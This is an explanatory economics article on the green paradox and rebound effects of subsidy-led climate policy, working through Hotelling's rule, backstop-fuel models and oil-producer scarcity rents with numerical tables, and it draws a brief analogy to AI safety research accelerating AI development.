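# The green paradox and rebound effects from technology-first climate policy, and the parallel with AI safety research

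## What technology-first climate policy is and how it could backfire

Technology-first climate policy makes clean energy or energy efficiency cheaper through research money, subsidies or mandates, without pricing or capping emissions. Examples include tax credits for wind farms, grants for battery research and rules that new cars must travel further on a litre of fuel. The term excludes carbon taxes and binding limits, which are legal ceilings that hold an activity below the level people would otherwise choose. The best-known attempt at a binding limit is the European Union's emissions trading system, which requires power stations and factories to hand in a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide (CO2) they emit and reduces the supply of permits over time.

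The United States has mostly taken the technology-first approach. A bill to cap national emissions passed the House of Representatives in 2009 but stalled in the Senate. When Congress passed a large climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022, it relied on tax credits. A company that built a wind or solar farm could claim either a payment for each kilowatt-hour it generated over ten years or a credit worth 30 percent of the project's cost, provided it met rules on wages and apprenticeships. The buyer of a new electric car could claim up to $7,500. Other credits went to battery factories, existing nuclear plants, heat pumps and carbon capture. The law did not limit how much coal or gas utilities could burn. It did include one charge on pollution, for methane leaks from large oil and gas facilities, but Congress has since postponed it until 2034.

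In July 2025 Congress ended much of the programme early through a budget law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The electric car credits ended on 30 September 2025, and the credits for home solar panels, heat pumps and insulation ended on 31 December. Wind and solar farms still qualify if construction started by 4 July 2026 or if they are running by the end of 2027. Battery, nuclear, geothermal and hydropower projects can claim the full credit if construction begins by the end of 2033, subject to new restrictions on ownership and parts from China and certain other countries. The United States therefore still has a technology-first policy, though a smaller one, and no national cap on CO2.

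### Two ways to get the opposite of what was intended

Cheaper clean energy will often reduce fossil fuel use, as most people expect, but economists have described two ways it might not.

One way it could backfire is through the owners of oil, gas and coal. An owner deciding whether to sell a barrel of oil now or leave it in the ground for later can compare today's profit with the present value of the later profit, which is the sum that would grow into it if invested today. At 5 percent interest, a profit of $100 in ten years has a present value of about $61. If the owner could make only $50 on the barrel today, waiting is more profitable. Now suppose governments subsidise electric cars so heavily that the owner expects a profit of only $70 in ten years. The present value drops to $43, and selling now is more profitable. If enough owners reason this way, more oil reaches the market now, today's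 price falls, and drivers burn more of it in the years before electric cars take over. Faster fossil fuel extraction caused by owners expecting climate policy or clean technology to cut future demand is called the green paradox.

Technology-first policy can also backfire through the buyers of energy. Cheaper energy and more efficient machines lower the cost of activities such as heating and driving, so people do more of them. How much more depends on elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another changes by 1 percent. If a 10 percent fall in the fuel cost of a kilometre leads people to drive 3 percent further, the elasticity is −0.3, with a minus sign because cost and distance move in opposite directions. Cars that need 10 percent less fuel per kilometre would then save about 7 percent of the fuel, instead of the 10 percent expected if people drove the same distance.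 The rebound effect is the share of the expected saving that is lost because people and firms use more. When it exceeds 100 percent, energy use ends up higher than before the improvement, which is backfire in economists' strict sense.

Similarly, if subsidised solar power lowers the price of electricity, it may create new demand as well as displace coal. The balance between these effects depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch between clean and dirty energy when relative prices change.

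The worry about energy use dates from 1865, when the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued in *The Coal Question* that more efficient steam engines had raised Britain's coal consumption, because each improvement made steam power worth using in more places. The extraction argument dates from 1992, when the British economist Peter Sinclair pointed out that fuel owners who expect a carbon tax to rise have a reason to pump sooner. He concluded that the tax rate should fall over time. Hans-Werner Sinn, a German economist, named this effect the green paradox in 2008 and extended the argument to subsidies, efficiency rules and anything else that threatens future fossil fuel sales. In his plain-language version, *The Green Paradox* (Sinn, 2012), he accuses governments of forgetting the fuel owners, whom he calls "the real climate makers". He favours a worldwide cap on the quantity of emissions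 as the remedy (*The Green Paradox*, Sinn, 2015).

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Critics of technology-first policy often conflate three claims: that emissions come earlier, that total energy use rises, and that total emissions end up higher than without the policy. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others. The invented numbers below, in units of energy over fifty years, illustrate the difference. Each unit of fossil energy emits the same amount of CO2.

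| | Fossil, years 1–25 | Fossil, years 26–50 | Clean, all 50 years | Total fossil | Total energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 50 | 50 | 20 | 100 | 120 |
| Owners sell early | 55 | 35 | 25 | 90 | 115 |
| Buyers use more energy | 45 | 45 | 50 | 90 | 140 |
| Total emissions rise | 55 | 50 | 40 | 105 | 145 |

When buyers use more energy, consumption is 20 units higher than it would be without the policy, and fossil use is 10 units lower. People have warmer houses, and the climate benefits too. Extra energy use harms the climate only to the extent that the energy comes from fossil fuel, or from clean supply that would otherwise have replaced fossil fuel.

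The case in which owners sell early is harder to judge. Near-term emissions rise, which economists call a weak green paradox, but the fifty-year total falls. A strong green paradox requires the present value of all climate damage to rise, and that can depend on the discount rate. Suppose every unit of fossil energy does the same damage whenever it burns, and the two periods are single dates 25 years apart. The policy adds 5 units of damage now and removes 15 later. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the 15 later units count as about 7 today, so the present value of damage falls. At 5 percent they count as a little over 4, which is less than the 5 units added, so the policy produces a strong green paradox.

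Economists who agree on how much oil will be extracted and when can therefore still disagree about the policy. Sinn accepts that a cheap enough substitute could reduce the total carbon released, and that this should satisfy anyone whose main aim is to keep that total down. But he doubts that reducing the total is worth more than delaying emissions.

Total emissions are higher than they would have been without the policy only in the last row of the table, which has 105 units of fossil energy against 100. Most people have this outcome in mind when they hear that clean energy support could make climate change worse, and it is a much stronger claim than either of the other two.

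### What would have happened without the policy

Each claim compares a world with the policy to a world without it, and nobody can observe both. Comparing emissions with those of earlier years doesn't solve this problem, because emissions also respond to population, incomes, weather and wars. They can keep rising even when clean energy holds them well below where they would have been. Sinn did something close to a before-and-after comparison in 2012, when he set the hundreds of billions spent on green programmes against the "relentlessly rising curve" of world emissions and concluded that in many cases the programmes achieved little or nothing. He may have been right about some of them, but rising emissions alone can't establish that.

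Energy-related CO2 emissions rose by about 0.4 percent in 2025 to a record of nearly 38.4 billion tonnes, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026). For 2026, Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects 38.2 billion tonnes of fossil CO2, 0.4 percent below its own figure for 2025. The two totals cover slightly different sources, so they can't be compared directly. The projection has oil emissions falling 1.9 percent and gas 0.3 percent, while coal rises 0.6 percent. It is preliminary, with a range from a fall of 1.5 percent to a rise of 0.6 percent, as Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports, so emissions could still rise in 2026.

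Clean electricity has grown very fast. World generation from clean sources rose by 887 terawatt-hours in 2025, more than the 849 terawatt-hour rise in electricity demand, according to WTOP's *Renewable energies overtook global electricity demand last year* (2026), a news account of the annual review by the energy think tank Ember. Renewables supplied just over a third of the world's electricity. Solar alone grew by 636 terawatt-hours, or 30 percent, according to Carbon Brief's *Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for ‘first time ever’* (2026). Fossil generation fell by 38 terawatt-hours, about 0.2 percent. Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026) attributes the fall to China and India, where fossil generation dropped in both countries in the same year for the first time this century. Cars, boilers and blast furnaces burn fuel outside the power sector, which is why total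 CO2 could rise in 2025 while fossil generation fell.

Fossil power and clean power rose together in most earlier years of this century, but this does not show whether one caused the other to grow. The emissions that solar, wind and electric vehicles avoid will grow by about 0.5 billion tonnes in 2026, offsetting about two thirds of the emissions growth from rising demand, according to *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. By a rough calculation, rising demand alone would then add around 0.75 billion tonnes, and the growth in clean technology would reduce that increase to about 0.25 billion. In a year with no other disturbance, emissions and solar output would therefore both rise. Someone comparing them with the previous year might blame solar for the increase, although on this estimate clean technology had prevented a further 0.5 billion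 tonnes of emissions.

The same mistake can make clean energy look more effective than it is. The projected fall in emissions in 2026 is due in large part to the war in Iran and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, which raised oil prices and cut oil use. The Straits Times' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026) reports that this would be the first annual fall since the pandemic year of 2020, and that Corinne Le Quéré, a climate scientist at the University of East Anglia, expects emissions to rise again once the oil tensions ease. Weather also affects emissions, so the same policies would have looked better in 2025 if the winter had been mild. The IEA estimates that cold winters in rich countries, weak winds, drought and similar conditions added about 90 million tonnes that year, roughly half of the increase from burning fuel.

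Researchers try to get round this by estimating what emissions would have been without clean technology, and their answers depend heavily on which technology they exclude. The IEA estimates that the solar, wind, nuclear, electric cars and heat pumps deployed since 2019 avoided about 3 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2025. *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) puts the amount avoided by clean electricity alone at 10.3 billion tonnes. The clean generation added in 2025 can't explain that figure. Coal plants emit roughly a tonne of CO2 per megawatt-hour, so even if coal had supplied all 887 terawatt-hours instead, emissions would have been only about 0.9 billion tonnes higher. The larger estimate almost certainly includes the whole clean fleet, including dams and reactors that are decades old.

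Neither estimate isolates the effect of policy, since companies would have built some of those solar farms without a subsidy. Calculations of avoided emissions also usually take energy demand as given and estimate which fossil plants would have run instead. They therefore leave out any extra demand created by cheap clean power and any oil that owners sold early because they expected a shift to electric cars. They can show that clean energy is large enough to matter, but measuring these two disputed responses takes evidence on how fuel owners and energy buyers behave.

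AI safety research aims to make AI systems reliable and keep them under human control. People who fund or carry out this research raise a similar worry about their own work. If safer systems are easier to sell and deploy, and there is no binding limit on risk, the research could speed up the development whose dangers it aims to reduce.

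## How the owner of a finite fuel deposit responds to a cheaper future substitute

The owner of an oil field can't replace the barrels it sells, so each barrel sold today is one it can't sell later. In 1931 the American economist Harold Hotelling worked out how this affects the price of a finite resource. Models of the green paradox start from his result, known as Hotelling's rule.

Suppose that oil costs nothing to extract, a barrel sells for $100 today and owners can earn 3 percent interest. An owner who sells a barrel now and invests the money will have $103 in a year, while an owner who waits will have whatever a barrel sells for then. If owners expect $101, they will prefer to sell now. The extra supply lowers today's price, and because it leaves less oil for next year, it raises the price expected then. If they expect $110, they will hold oil back, which raises today's price and lowers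 the price expected next year. Owners stop shifting their sales only when next year's expected price is 3 percent above today's, because selling and waiting are then equally profitable. The same reasoning applies to every pair of consecutive years, so the price rises at the rate of interest for as long as owners have oil to sell.

When extraction costs money, the owner compares profits instead of prices. Sinn (2008), in *Public policies against global warming*, writes the condition as:

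interest rate = yearly rise in price ÷ (price − extraction cost)

He estimates that in 2006 crude oil cost an average of about $10 a barrel to produce and sold for an average of about $65. If the whole $55 difference were scarcity rent, an interest rate of 3 percent would require the price to rise by $1.65 in a year, or about 2.5 percent.

The rule determines how fast the price rises, while the starting price depends on the size of the stock. Only one starting price lets owners sell exactly the whole stock. If the price starts higher, buyers take so little each year that some of the oil is never sold, and owners could have earned more by charging less. If it starts lower, the oil runs out while buyers would still pay more, and anyone who had kept some back would have made a large profit.

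### Adding a backstop and then making it cheaper

Suppose that a synthetic fuel can replace oil completely, in any quantity, at $130 a barrel. Such a substitute is called a backstop. Once it is on sale, nobody will pay more than $130 for oil. The oil price still rises at the rate of interest, but it stops at $130, and owners plan to sell their last barrel just as it gets there. The scarcity rent on a barrel today is therefore $130 discounted from the date of the switch. Fouquet (2015), in *The allocation of energy resources in the very long run*, describes William Nordhaus's 1973 model, in which the owner's rent also depends on the cost of the backstop, the interest rate and the switching date.

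A worked example shows how much a cheaper backstop can matter. The stock is 100 units, extraction costs nothing, the interest rate is 3 percent, and the price elasticity of demand is 0.59 in absolute value. The interest rate and elasticity come from *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation* (Norman and Schlenker, 2024), which uses them to illustrate a model without a backstop.

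The price rises by 3 percent a year and each 1 percent rise cuts purchases by 0.59 percent, so extraction shrinks by 1.77 percent a year. A flow that shrinks at that rate for ever adds up to its starting level divided by 0.0177. Without a backstop, a stock of 100 therefore allows initial extraction of 1.77 units a year. With a backstop, sales of oil end when the price reaches the backstop's price. Owners can use the oil that they would have sold after that date to sell more in every earlier year, and the formula gains one term:

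initial extraction = (interest rate × elasticity × stock) + demand at the backstop price

If buyers would want 0.5 units a year at the backstop price, initial extraction is 1.77 + 0.5 = 2.27 units a year, and the stock runs out in about year 85. Suppose governments pay for research that lowers the backstop price enough to double this demand to 1.0 units a year. Initial extraction rises 22 percent, to 2.77 units a year, and the stock runs out in about year 58.

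| | Dearer backstop | Cheaper backstop |
|---|---|---|
| Backstop price | $130 | $40 |
| Demand at that price, units a year | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Oil price today | $10.00 | $7.14 |
| Initial extraction, units a year | 2.27 | 2.77 |
| Extracted by year 25 | 46 | 56 |
| Extracted by year 50 | 75 | 92 |
| Stock runs out | about year 85 | about year 58 |
| Total extracted | 100 | 100 |

The dollar figures are illustrative and start from an oil price of $10 before the change. Only the ratios between them matter.

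Under the original plan, the oil price would have passed $40 in about year 46, and owners would have sold their last 28 units at prices between $40 and $130. Once a $40 substitute is on its way, nobody will pay those prices. The owners of these 28 units have to sell them earlier instead, which lowers the price in those earlier years. Some owners who had planned to sell in those years then sell even earlier. This continues until the price again rises by 3 percent a year from today to the date of the switch, but from a lower starting price. Even an owner who had planned to sell this year gets 29 percent less per barrel. Buyers use more oil at the lower price, so extraction is higher in every year until the stock is gone.

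A cheaper backstop makes owners poorer, but the total they extract does not change, because oil that costs nothing to extract is worth selling at any price above zero. The same 100 units of emissions arrive sooner. If each unit does the same damage whenever it is emitted, the present value of the damage rises at any positive discount rate, and at a rate of 3 percent it rises by about 16 percent. This example produces a strong green paradox as well as a weak one. Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf report in *Going Full Circle* (2013) that the economist Reyer Gerlagh reached the same result in 2011 for a perfect substitute and a constant extraction cost.

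Owners can respond to the cheaper backstop before it exists. Nobody uses it before year 58, so owners only need to believe that it will be on sale by then. Research funding could therefore raise emissions decades before it produces anything people can buy.

Demand in the example responds weakly to price, however, so the backstop price must fall by 69 percent to double demand and raise initial extraction by 22 percent. A 20 percent cut would raise initial extraction by only about 3 percent. The effect is also smaller if buyers respond less to price. With an elasticity of 0.3 and the same starting demand of 0.5, the 69 percent cut would raise initial extraction by 15 percent instead of 22. Di Maria and colleagues describe the same pattern in numerical work by Quentin Grafton and his co-authors on subsidies for alternative energy.

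### Sinn's argument about rising taxes

Sinn's original argument concerned carbon taxes as much as substitutes. A decades-long tax on oil reduces what the owner earns by selling today, which is a reason to wait. It also reduces what the owner can expect to earn later, which is a reason to sell now. The outcome depends on which loss is larger in present value, and so on how the tax changes over time.

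For example, an owner might pay a tax of $20 on each barrel sold today. If the tax is still $20 in ten years, its present value at 3 percent interest is about $15. Waiting saves the owner about $5 a barrel, so the tax slows extraction. If the tax rises by 3 percent a year, to about $27 in ten years, its present value is $20 whenever the owner sells, so it does not affect timing. If it rises to $40 in ten years, its present value is about $30, and the owner can save about $10 a barrel by selling now.

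Sinn works through several kinds of tax:

| Tax | How it changes over time | Effect on extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage of profit | Constant | Unchanged |
| Percentage of profit | Rising | Faster |
| Sum per barrel | Constant | Slower |
| Sum per barrel | Rising at the interest rate | Unchanged |
| Sum per barrel | Rising faster than the interest rate | Faster |
| Percentage of sale price | Constant | Slightly slower, or unchanged if extraction is free |
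| Percentage of sale price | Rising faster than a low threshold | Faster |

A profit tax at a constant rate doesn't change when the owner sells, because it takes the same share of the profit whichever year they choose. A constant percentage tax on the sale price has almost the same effect when extraction is cheap. The only difference is that the owner can't deduct extraction costs, which gives them a small reason to delay those costs.

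The threshold in the last row is the interest rate multiplied by the share of extraction cost in the price. With interest at 3 percent and costs at 15 percent of the price, the threshold is 0.45 percent a year. A tax of 20 percent could then rise only to about 20.09 percent after a year without speeding up extraction, so almost any noticeable increase would speed it up.

This also helps explain Sinclair's conclusion that the tax rate should fall over time. When the oil price is rising, a constant tax per barrel is a shrinking percentage of the price. A government could therefore follow his advice without reducing the dollars it collects on each barrel.

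Governments and their advisers usually recommend the opposite, a carbon tax that starts low to give people time to adapt and rises as the damage grows. Sinn accepts that a constant tax per tonne of carbon would slow extraction in principle, but he doubts that any government could promise to keep it constant. As the world warms, voters will ask for stricter policy, and owners who expect this will extract sooner. He compares them to a farmer who harvests in a drizzle because he expects a downpour.

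### From taxes to subsidies

Sinn applies the same reasoning to subsidies and efficiency rules using the "price wedge", which is the amount a policy would lower the price owners receive in each year if they kept to their old extraction plans. According to his 2015 version of the rule, owners sell sooner if the present value of the wedge grows over time, wait if it shrinks, and keep to their plans if it stays the same.

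Technology-first policy speeds up extraction only if the present value of the owners' later losses is greater than their loss today. Suppose a subsidy for electric cars lowers the oil price by $5 a barrel now and by $5 in ten years. At a 3% interest rate, the later loss has a present value of only $3.72, so owners gain by waiting. If the loss will instead grow to $10 in ten years, its present value is $7.44, and they gain by selling sooner. Research on a fuel that nobody can buy yet is the worst case, because it costs owners nothing today and may cost them a great deal later. Subsidies that put electric cars on the road this year also reduce owners' present sales, so they are less likely to speed up extraction unless owners expect the cars to keep getting cheaper or the subsidies to grow.

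### How cheap a substitute would have to be

If substitutes made owners leave enough fuel in the ground, earlier extraction would matter much less. Sinn thinks this is unlikely because fuel prices are so far above extraction costs. A substitute strands only the fuel that costs more to extract than the substitute costs to make. If oil costs $10 a barrel to extract, a substitute at $40 reduces the owner's profit to $30 a barrel at most, but extraction is still profitable. The substitute would have to cost less than $10 before the owner left the oil in the ground. Saudi Arabia can extract oil from most of its fields for less than $10 a barrel, according to Norman and Schlenker, while oil trades at $60 to $80.

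This argument is strong for Saudi oil but weaker for the world as a whole. Some owners have much higher costs, and a substitute could put them out of business while leaving Saudi Arabia with a profit. The gap between price and cost is also not all scarcity rent. Part of it exists because the market needs oil from expensive fields, and part because large producers hold back output to raise the price. An average cost of $10 is therefore little help in estimating how much of the world's oil would stay in the ground if a substitute cost $40.

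Sinn's own model has no backstop. He assumes that someone will always be willing to pay more for oil as it becomes scarce, so owners eventually sell the whole stock. In 2008 he defended this assumption by pointing to the weaknesses of each substitute. Liquid hydrogen takes up four times as much space as petrol, which makes it a poor fuel for helicopters and fighter planes. Growing enough biofuel for all the world's transport would take 1.4 billion hectares, which he gives as the world's total agricultural area. In 2015 he added that Germany would have needed 3,500 pumped-storage plants, which store electricity by pumping water uphill, to even out its wind and solar power in 2013. It had fewer than 35. Batteries have become much cheaper since then, which weakens his argument about cars and about electricity after sunset. His argument is still reasonable for long-distance aircraft and windless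 weeks in winter.

But a poor substitute can remove even the weak green paradox. Gerlagh also studied a clean fuel that replaces fossil fuel only partly, again with a constant extraction cost. In that model, as Di Maria and colleagues describe it, making the clean fuel cheaper reduces the owners' rent and makes the stock last longer, without raising extraction today. One likely reason is that some buyers still want the fossil fuel, so owners don't face a date after which they can't sell it.

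Adding a backstop can also change how a tax affects extraction. Österle (2012), in *Fossil Fuel Extraction and Climate Policy*, showed that the rising sales tax that has no effect on extraction in Sinn's model lowers it at every date when there is a backstop. Buyers won't pay more than the backstop price, so an owner whose costs are close to that price can't also pay the tax and make a profit. This result depends on extraction costs rising as deposits run down, which the worked example leaves out.

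### Owners who might lose their deposits

Sinn thinks many owners, unlike the one described so far, are not certain of keeping their oil. A ruling family may fear a coup, and a company may fear that a new government will seize its fields. If an owner has a 2 percent chance each year of losing the deposit, oil in the ground has to gain 5 percent a year in value, instead of 3, to be worth keeping. In the worked example with the more expensive backstop, this would raise initial extraction from 2.27 units to 3.45, a bigger increase than cutting the backstop price by 69 percent produces.

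In 2008 Sinn estimated that Venezuela, the Middle East and the former Soviet Union held 70 to 80 percent of the world's oil reserves and about three quarters of its gas. If their rulers feel insecure, they extract faster than they would under secure ownership, even without climate policy. Sinn regards climate policy as another threat of this kind, since an owner loses the value of a deposit whether soldiers seize it or electric cars make it worthless.

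The evidence Sinn cites that political risk speeds up extraction is mixed. Henning Bohn and Robert Deacon found in 2000 that political risk can slow extraction, because it discourages companies from investing in exploration and equipment. They also found that dictators tend to conserve oil more than democracies do, and that frequent coups or changes of constitution tend to speed up extraction. Sinn takes the comparison of dictators and democracies as support for his view, arguing that ruling clans see democracy as a threat to their property. That is possible, but it is a guess about motives, and the overall finding goes against his view.

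### What has to be true for the model to work

The worked example assumes a fixed stock of oil, full foresight, secure ownership and freely variable output. If ownership is insecure, owners extract faster from the start. The other three assumptions matter more for whether a cheaper backstop has the effect described.

In a model with a fixed stock, owners know how much oil exists and spend nothing to find more. In reality, companies have to explore for oil, and they explore less when they expect lower prices. Some of the 100 units might then never be found.

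Full foresight means that owners know the price of oil for decades ahead and believe what governments announce. Owners can have a reason to sell early without being certain, because even a one in four chance of a cheap substitute lowers the price they can expect. But if they dismiss the possibility altogether, they have no reason to sell early. In 2015, Sinn argued that owners' fear of green policy explains why the inflation-adjusted oil price was about the same as just before it jumped in May 1979, although Hotelling's rule predicts a rising price. Unexpected oil discoveries would also have kept the price down, so the price alone can't show that owners were reacting to climate policy.

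If owners can vary output freely, they can raise extraction by 22 percent on the day they hear about the cheaper backstop. Norman and Schlenker, citing research by Soren Anderson, Ryan Kellogg and Stephen Salant, point out that real wells don't work this way. Once a company has drilled a well, closing it is expensive, so the company usually lets it run while the flow gradually declines. To sell much more oil, owners would have to pay for new wells just after learning that the price would be lower than they had expected.

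## Rising extraction costs and forgone investment as offsetting forces

The fixed-stock model also leaves out rising extraction costs. Owners run out of cheap oil long before they run out of oil, so a cheaper substitute can leave some of the more expensive oil in the ground. This weakens the green paradox, as does the need to pay for new wells in advance, and economists have tried to estimate by how much.

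### Each barrel costs more than the last

*Too Much Oil* (Gerlagh 2010) tests for both the weak and the strong green paradox. It assumes that the harm from a tonne of emissions grows at less than the interest rate, so an earlier tonne always counts for more than a later one.

Even under a strong green paradox, a cheaper substitute can still leave people better off overall, because energy buyers gain more from lower prices than fuel owners lose. Gerlagh concludes only that governments would then have no climate reason to support clean energy research more generously than other research.

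Gerlagh then lets the cost of extraction rise with the amount already extracted. Owners stop once extracting the next barrel would cost more than buying the substitute, so a cheaper substitute reduces total extraction. But it still gives owners a reason to sell sooner.

Suppose the periods are about 23 years apart. At 3 percent interest, a dollar earned in period two is worth 50 cents in period one. The oil price in period one is 100 minus the quantity sold. The cost of extracting each unit equals the number of units extracted so far, so the fortieth unit costs 40. In period two, a substitute goes on sale at 80, and demand is high enough that buyers need both it and oil, so oil also sells for 80. Owners extract until the next unit would cost more than 80, for a total of 80 units over both periods.

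If owners sell 40 units in period one, the price is 60 and the last unit costs 40 to extract, so they make a profit of 20 on it. If they kept that unit until period two, they would sell it for 80 and make a profit of 40, worth 20 in period one. Selling and waiting are equally profitable, so owners have no reason to change their plans.

Now suppose that research cuts the price of the substitute to 70. Keeping the fortieth unit would bring a profit of only 30, worth 15 in period one, so owners prefer to sell it now, along with a few more. They stop when selling and waiting are equally profitable again:

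(100 − quantity) − quantity = 0.5 × (substitute price − quantity)

The left side is the profit on the last unit sold in period one, and the right side is the present value of keeping it. Solving for the quantity gives (200 − substitute price) ÷ 3, which is 40 when the substitute costs 80 and 43.3 when it costs 70. The table compares this case with a fixed stock of 80 units that cost nothing to extract.

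| | Substitute at 80 | Substitute at 70 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising costs, period one | 40 | 43.3 | +3.3 |
| Rising costs, period two | 40 | 26.7 | −13.3 |
| Rising costs, total | 80 | 70 | −10 |
| Fixed stock, period one | 60 | 65 | +5 |
| Fixed stock, period two | 20 | 15 | −5 |
| Fixed stock, total | 80 | 80 | 0 |

With rising extraction costs there is still a weak green paradox, because period-one extraction rises by 3.3 units, but period-two extraction falls by 13.3, four times as much. Climate damage therefore rises only if a later tonne does less than a quarter of the harm of an early one. For periods 23 years apart, this requires discounting climate damage at about 6 percent a year, twice the rate at which owners discount their profits. With the fixed stock, damage rises if a later tonne does even slightly less harm than an early one.

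This result doesn't depend on the choice of 80 and 70. For damage to rise in the rising-cost example, the later tonne must count for less than half of the owners' discount factor, which is 0.25 here. If a tonne does the same harm whenever it is emitted, and governments discount that harm at the owners' interest rate, the later tonne counts for 0.5 and damage falls. Gerlagh proves a matching result for a model that runs over many years, where a cheaper substitute always produces a weak green paradox and never a strong one if demand is linear and costs rise linearly.

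The example is also a hard test, because nobody can buy the substitute in period one, which is the worst case in Sinn's analysis.

### Why coal differs from oil

Gerlagh sketches, but doesn't prove, what would happen if extraction costs didn't rise in a straight line. If extraction stays cheap for most of the stock and then quickly becomes expensive, the first cuts in the substitute's price strand little fuel and mostly make owners sell sooner, so damage rises. Damage starts to fall only when the substitute gets cheap enough to compete with the low-cost deposits. If costs are nearly level around the point where the substitute takes over, even a small cut in its price strands a lot of fuel, and damage falls from the start.

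Oil may be closer to the pattern in which early price cuts do harm. In 2021 Aaron Brady of S&P Global estimated that 90 percent of oil projects through 2040 would break even at less than $50 a barrel. A substitute that competes with oil at $60 would therefore make less than a tenth of these projects unprofitable. It would have to compete at well below $50 to make most of them unprofitable, which supports Sinn's doubts about how much oil a substitute could keep in the ground.

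Coal is more promising. Gerlagh described its extraction costs as relatively flat. He put coal reserves at 500 to 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, against 120 to 250 billion for conventional oil, including undiscovered oil. He estimated that the world had to emit well under 500 billion tonnes after 2010 to have a good chance of keeping warming below 2°C. Most of the fuel that has to stay in the ground is therefore coal, along with unconventional oil such as tar sands. Power companies can switch away from coal before exhausting the cheap deposits, as long as a substitute costs less.

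Because coal costs are flat, a subsidy can also fail completely. The review *Global Warming and the Green Paradox* (van der Ploeg and Withagen, 2015) points out that, in a simple model, subsidising renewables has no effect as long as they remain more expensive than coal. Once the subsidy brings their price just below that of coal, buyers switch, which benefits the climate. Whether the policy is worth the money depends on how large the subsidy has to be.

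For oil, van der Ploeg and Withagen conclude that a subsidy for clean energy usually speeds up extraction at first but leaves more oil in the ground in the end. The present value of damage may go up or down, depending on how much weight people give to early emissions. It clearly goes up if the clean fuel gets only slightly cheaper and owners still extract all their oil, as in the fixed-stock model. Where carbon is very harmful and clean energy costs more than extracting the last barrel, they find that a small tax on clean energy would leave society better off, because it would spread oil use over a longer period. This result applies only while clean energy is too expensive to keep any oil in the ground.

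### How much of the later saving is lost

In their review, van der Ploeg and Withagen report a result similar to Gerlagh's finding that a partial substitute need not raise extraction today. They consider clean energy that gets more expensive as suppliers produce more of it, for example because the best sites for wind farms are limited. Subsidizing this energy can slow extraction from the start because it immediately takes customers from fossil fuel. This happens in their model when extraction costs are constant and demand is linear. Under other assumptions about demand, a subsidy can still speed up extraction.

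Technical progress could make the green paradox more likely. Van der Ploeg and Withagen describe work by the economist Ngo Van Long, who found that if clean energy becomes a close enough substitute for oil, extraction today rises. Better batteries could have this effect because oil owners would expect to lose customers who currently have no alternative. But when extraction costs rise, better batteries also help keep some fuel in the ground, so they don't necessarily increase climate damage.

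Thomas Michielsen used published estimates of how buyers respond to prices to calculate how much of a later emissions saving would be offset by higher emissions beforehand. Van der Ploeg and Withagen report his results as 7 to 8 percent for cheaper bioenergy and about 5 percent for cheaper renewable electricity. In the two-period example with rising costs, the offset is 25 percent. If Michielsen is right, avoiding 100 tonnes later would add 5 to 8 tonnes now, and climate damage would rise only if a later tonne did less than 5 to 8 percent as much harm as an early one.

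The loss is small partly because different fuels have different uses. Transport uses most of the oil, and power stations burn most of the coal. People don't use much more electricity when it gets cheaper, so coal owners would have to cut their prices a lot to sell more today.

Jensen, Mohlin and colleagues (2015) review extraction costs and other factors in *An Introduction to the Green Paradox*, including limits on how fast owners can extract and emissions that move to countries without climate policy. They conclude that these factors sometimes strengthen the case for concern about the green paradox but mostly weaken it. Limits on extraction speed are especially important for oil.

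### Producers have to drill before they can sell

Oil companies respond to prices mainly by changing how many new wells they drill, because the flow from existing wells declines whatever the price. If they expect demand to fall during a well's lifetime, the well is worth less to them and they may not drill it. This is an example of the disinvestment effect, the reduction in output when an expected fall in demand makes new wells, mines or power plants unprofitable.

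Kellogg (2024), in *The End of Oil*, compares this effect with the green paradox in a model of the world oil market. The National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, released it as a working paper without peer review. In the model, companies drill until

value of a new well = cost of drilling it + scarcity rent

A well's value is the present value of the oil it will produce. Each additional well costs more to drill when more drilling is under way. The scarcity rent is what a company gives up by using a drilling site now instead of keeping it for later. When companies expect demand to fall, the scarcity rent drops, which is a reason to drill more now, but the value of a new well also drops, which is a reason to drill less. Drilling increases now only if the scarcity rent drops by more than the value of a new well.

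Kellogg's figures for conventional producers outside OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, show why disinvestment can outweigh the incentive to extract oil sooner. A new well in 2023 was worth about $84 a barrel, made up of about $81 in drilling costs and $2.77 in scarcity rent. Output from a conventional well shrinks by 8 percent a year and companies discount future income at 9 percent, so income after year ten makes up about 18 percent of the well's value. If companies expect the oil price to halve in ten years and stay there, the well's value falls by about 9 percent, or nearly $8 a barrel. Lower scarcity rent can offset at most $2.77 of that loss, so companies drill less.

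If the price will instead halve in twenty years, the well loses only about $1.40 a barrel. The scarcity rent could fall by more than that, and companies would then drill more. A substitute that is decades away is therefore more likely to speed up extraction than one that will soon be on sale, which matters for research funding. But because the rent is so small, these producers would increase their drilling by at most about 2 percent.

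### Four kinds of oil producer

Kellogg divides the world's producers into four groups. The first is core OPEC (Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates), which has the lowest costs and holds back output to raise the price. The second is the other members of OPEC and its allies, including Russia, Iraq and Iran. The third is the rest of the world's conventional producers, and the fourth is shale oil producers.

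| | Output in 2023, million barrels a day | Reserves, billion barrels | Discount rate | Yearly decline of a well | Scarcity rent per barrel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core OPEC | 15.4 | 394 | 3% | 8% | $30.88 |
| Other OPEC and allies | 30.4 | 542 | 9% | 8% | under $4 |
| Conventional, elsewhere | 28.5 | 563 | 9% | 8% | $2.77 |
| Shale | 8.4 | 125 | 9% | 30% | under $4 |

The discount rates largely determine the scarcity rents. A profit of $100 a barrel in 2070 is worth about $25 in 2023 to a producer that discounts at 3 percent, but less than $2 to one that discounts at 9 percent. The producer with the higher rate has little reason to save oil for 2070, so it would hardly change its plans on learning that oil will be worthless by then. This seriously weakens the argument that most of the gap between the oil price and the cost of extraction is scarcity rent. In Kellogg's model, even core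 OPEC has a rent of only $31 a barrel when oil sells for about $82.

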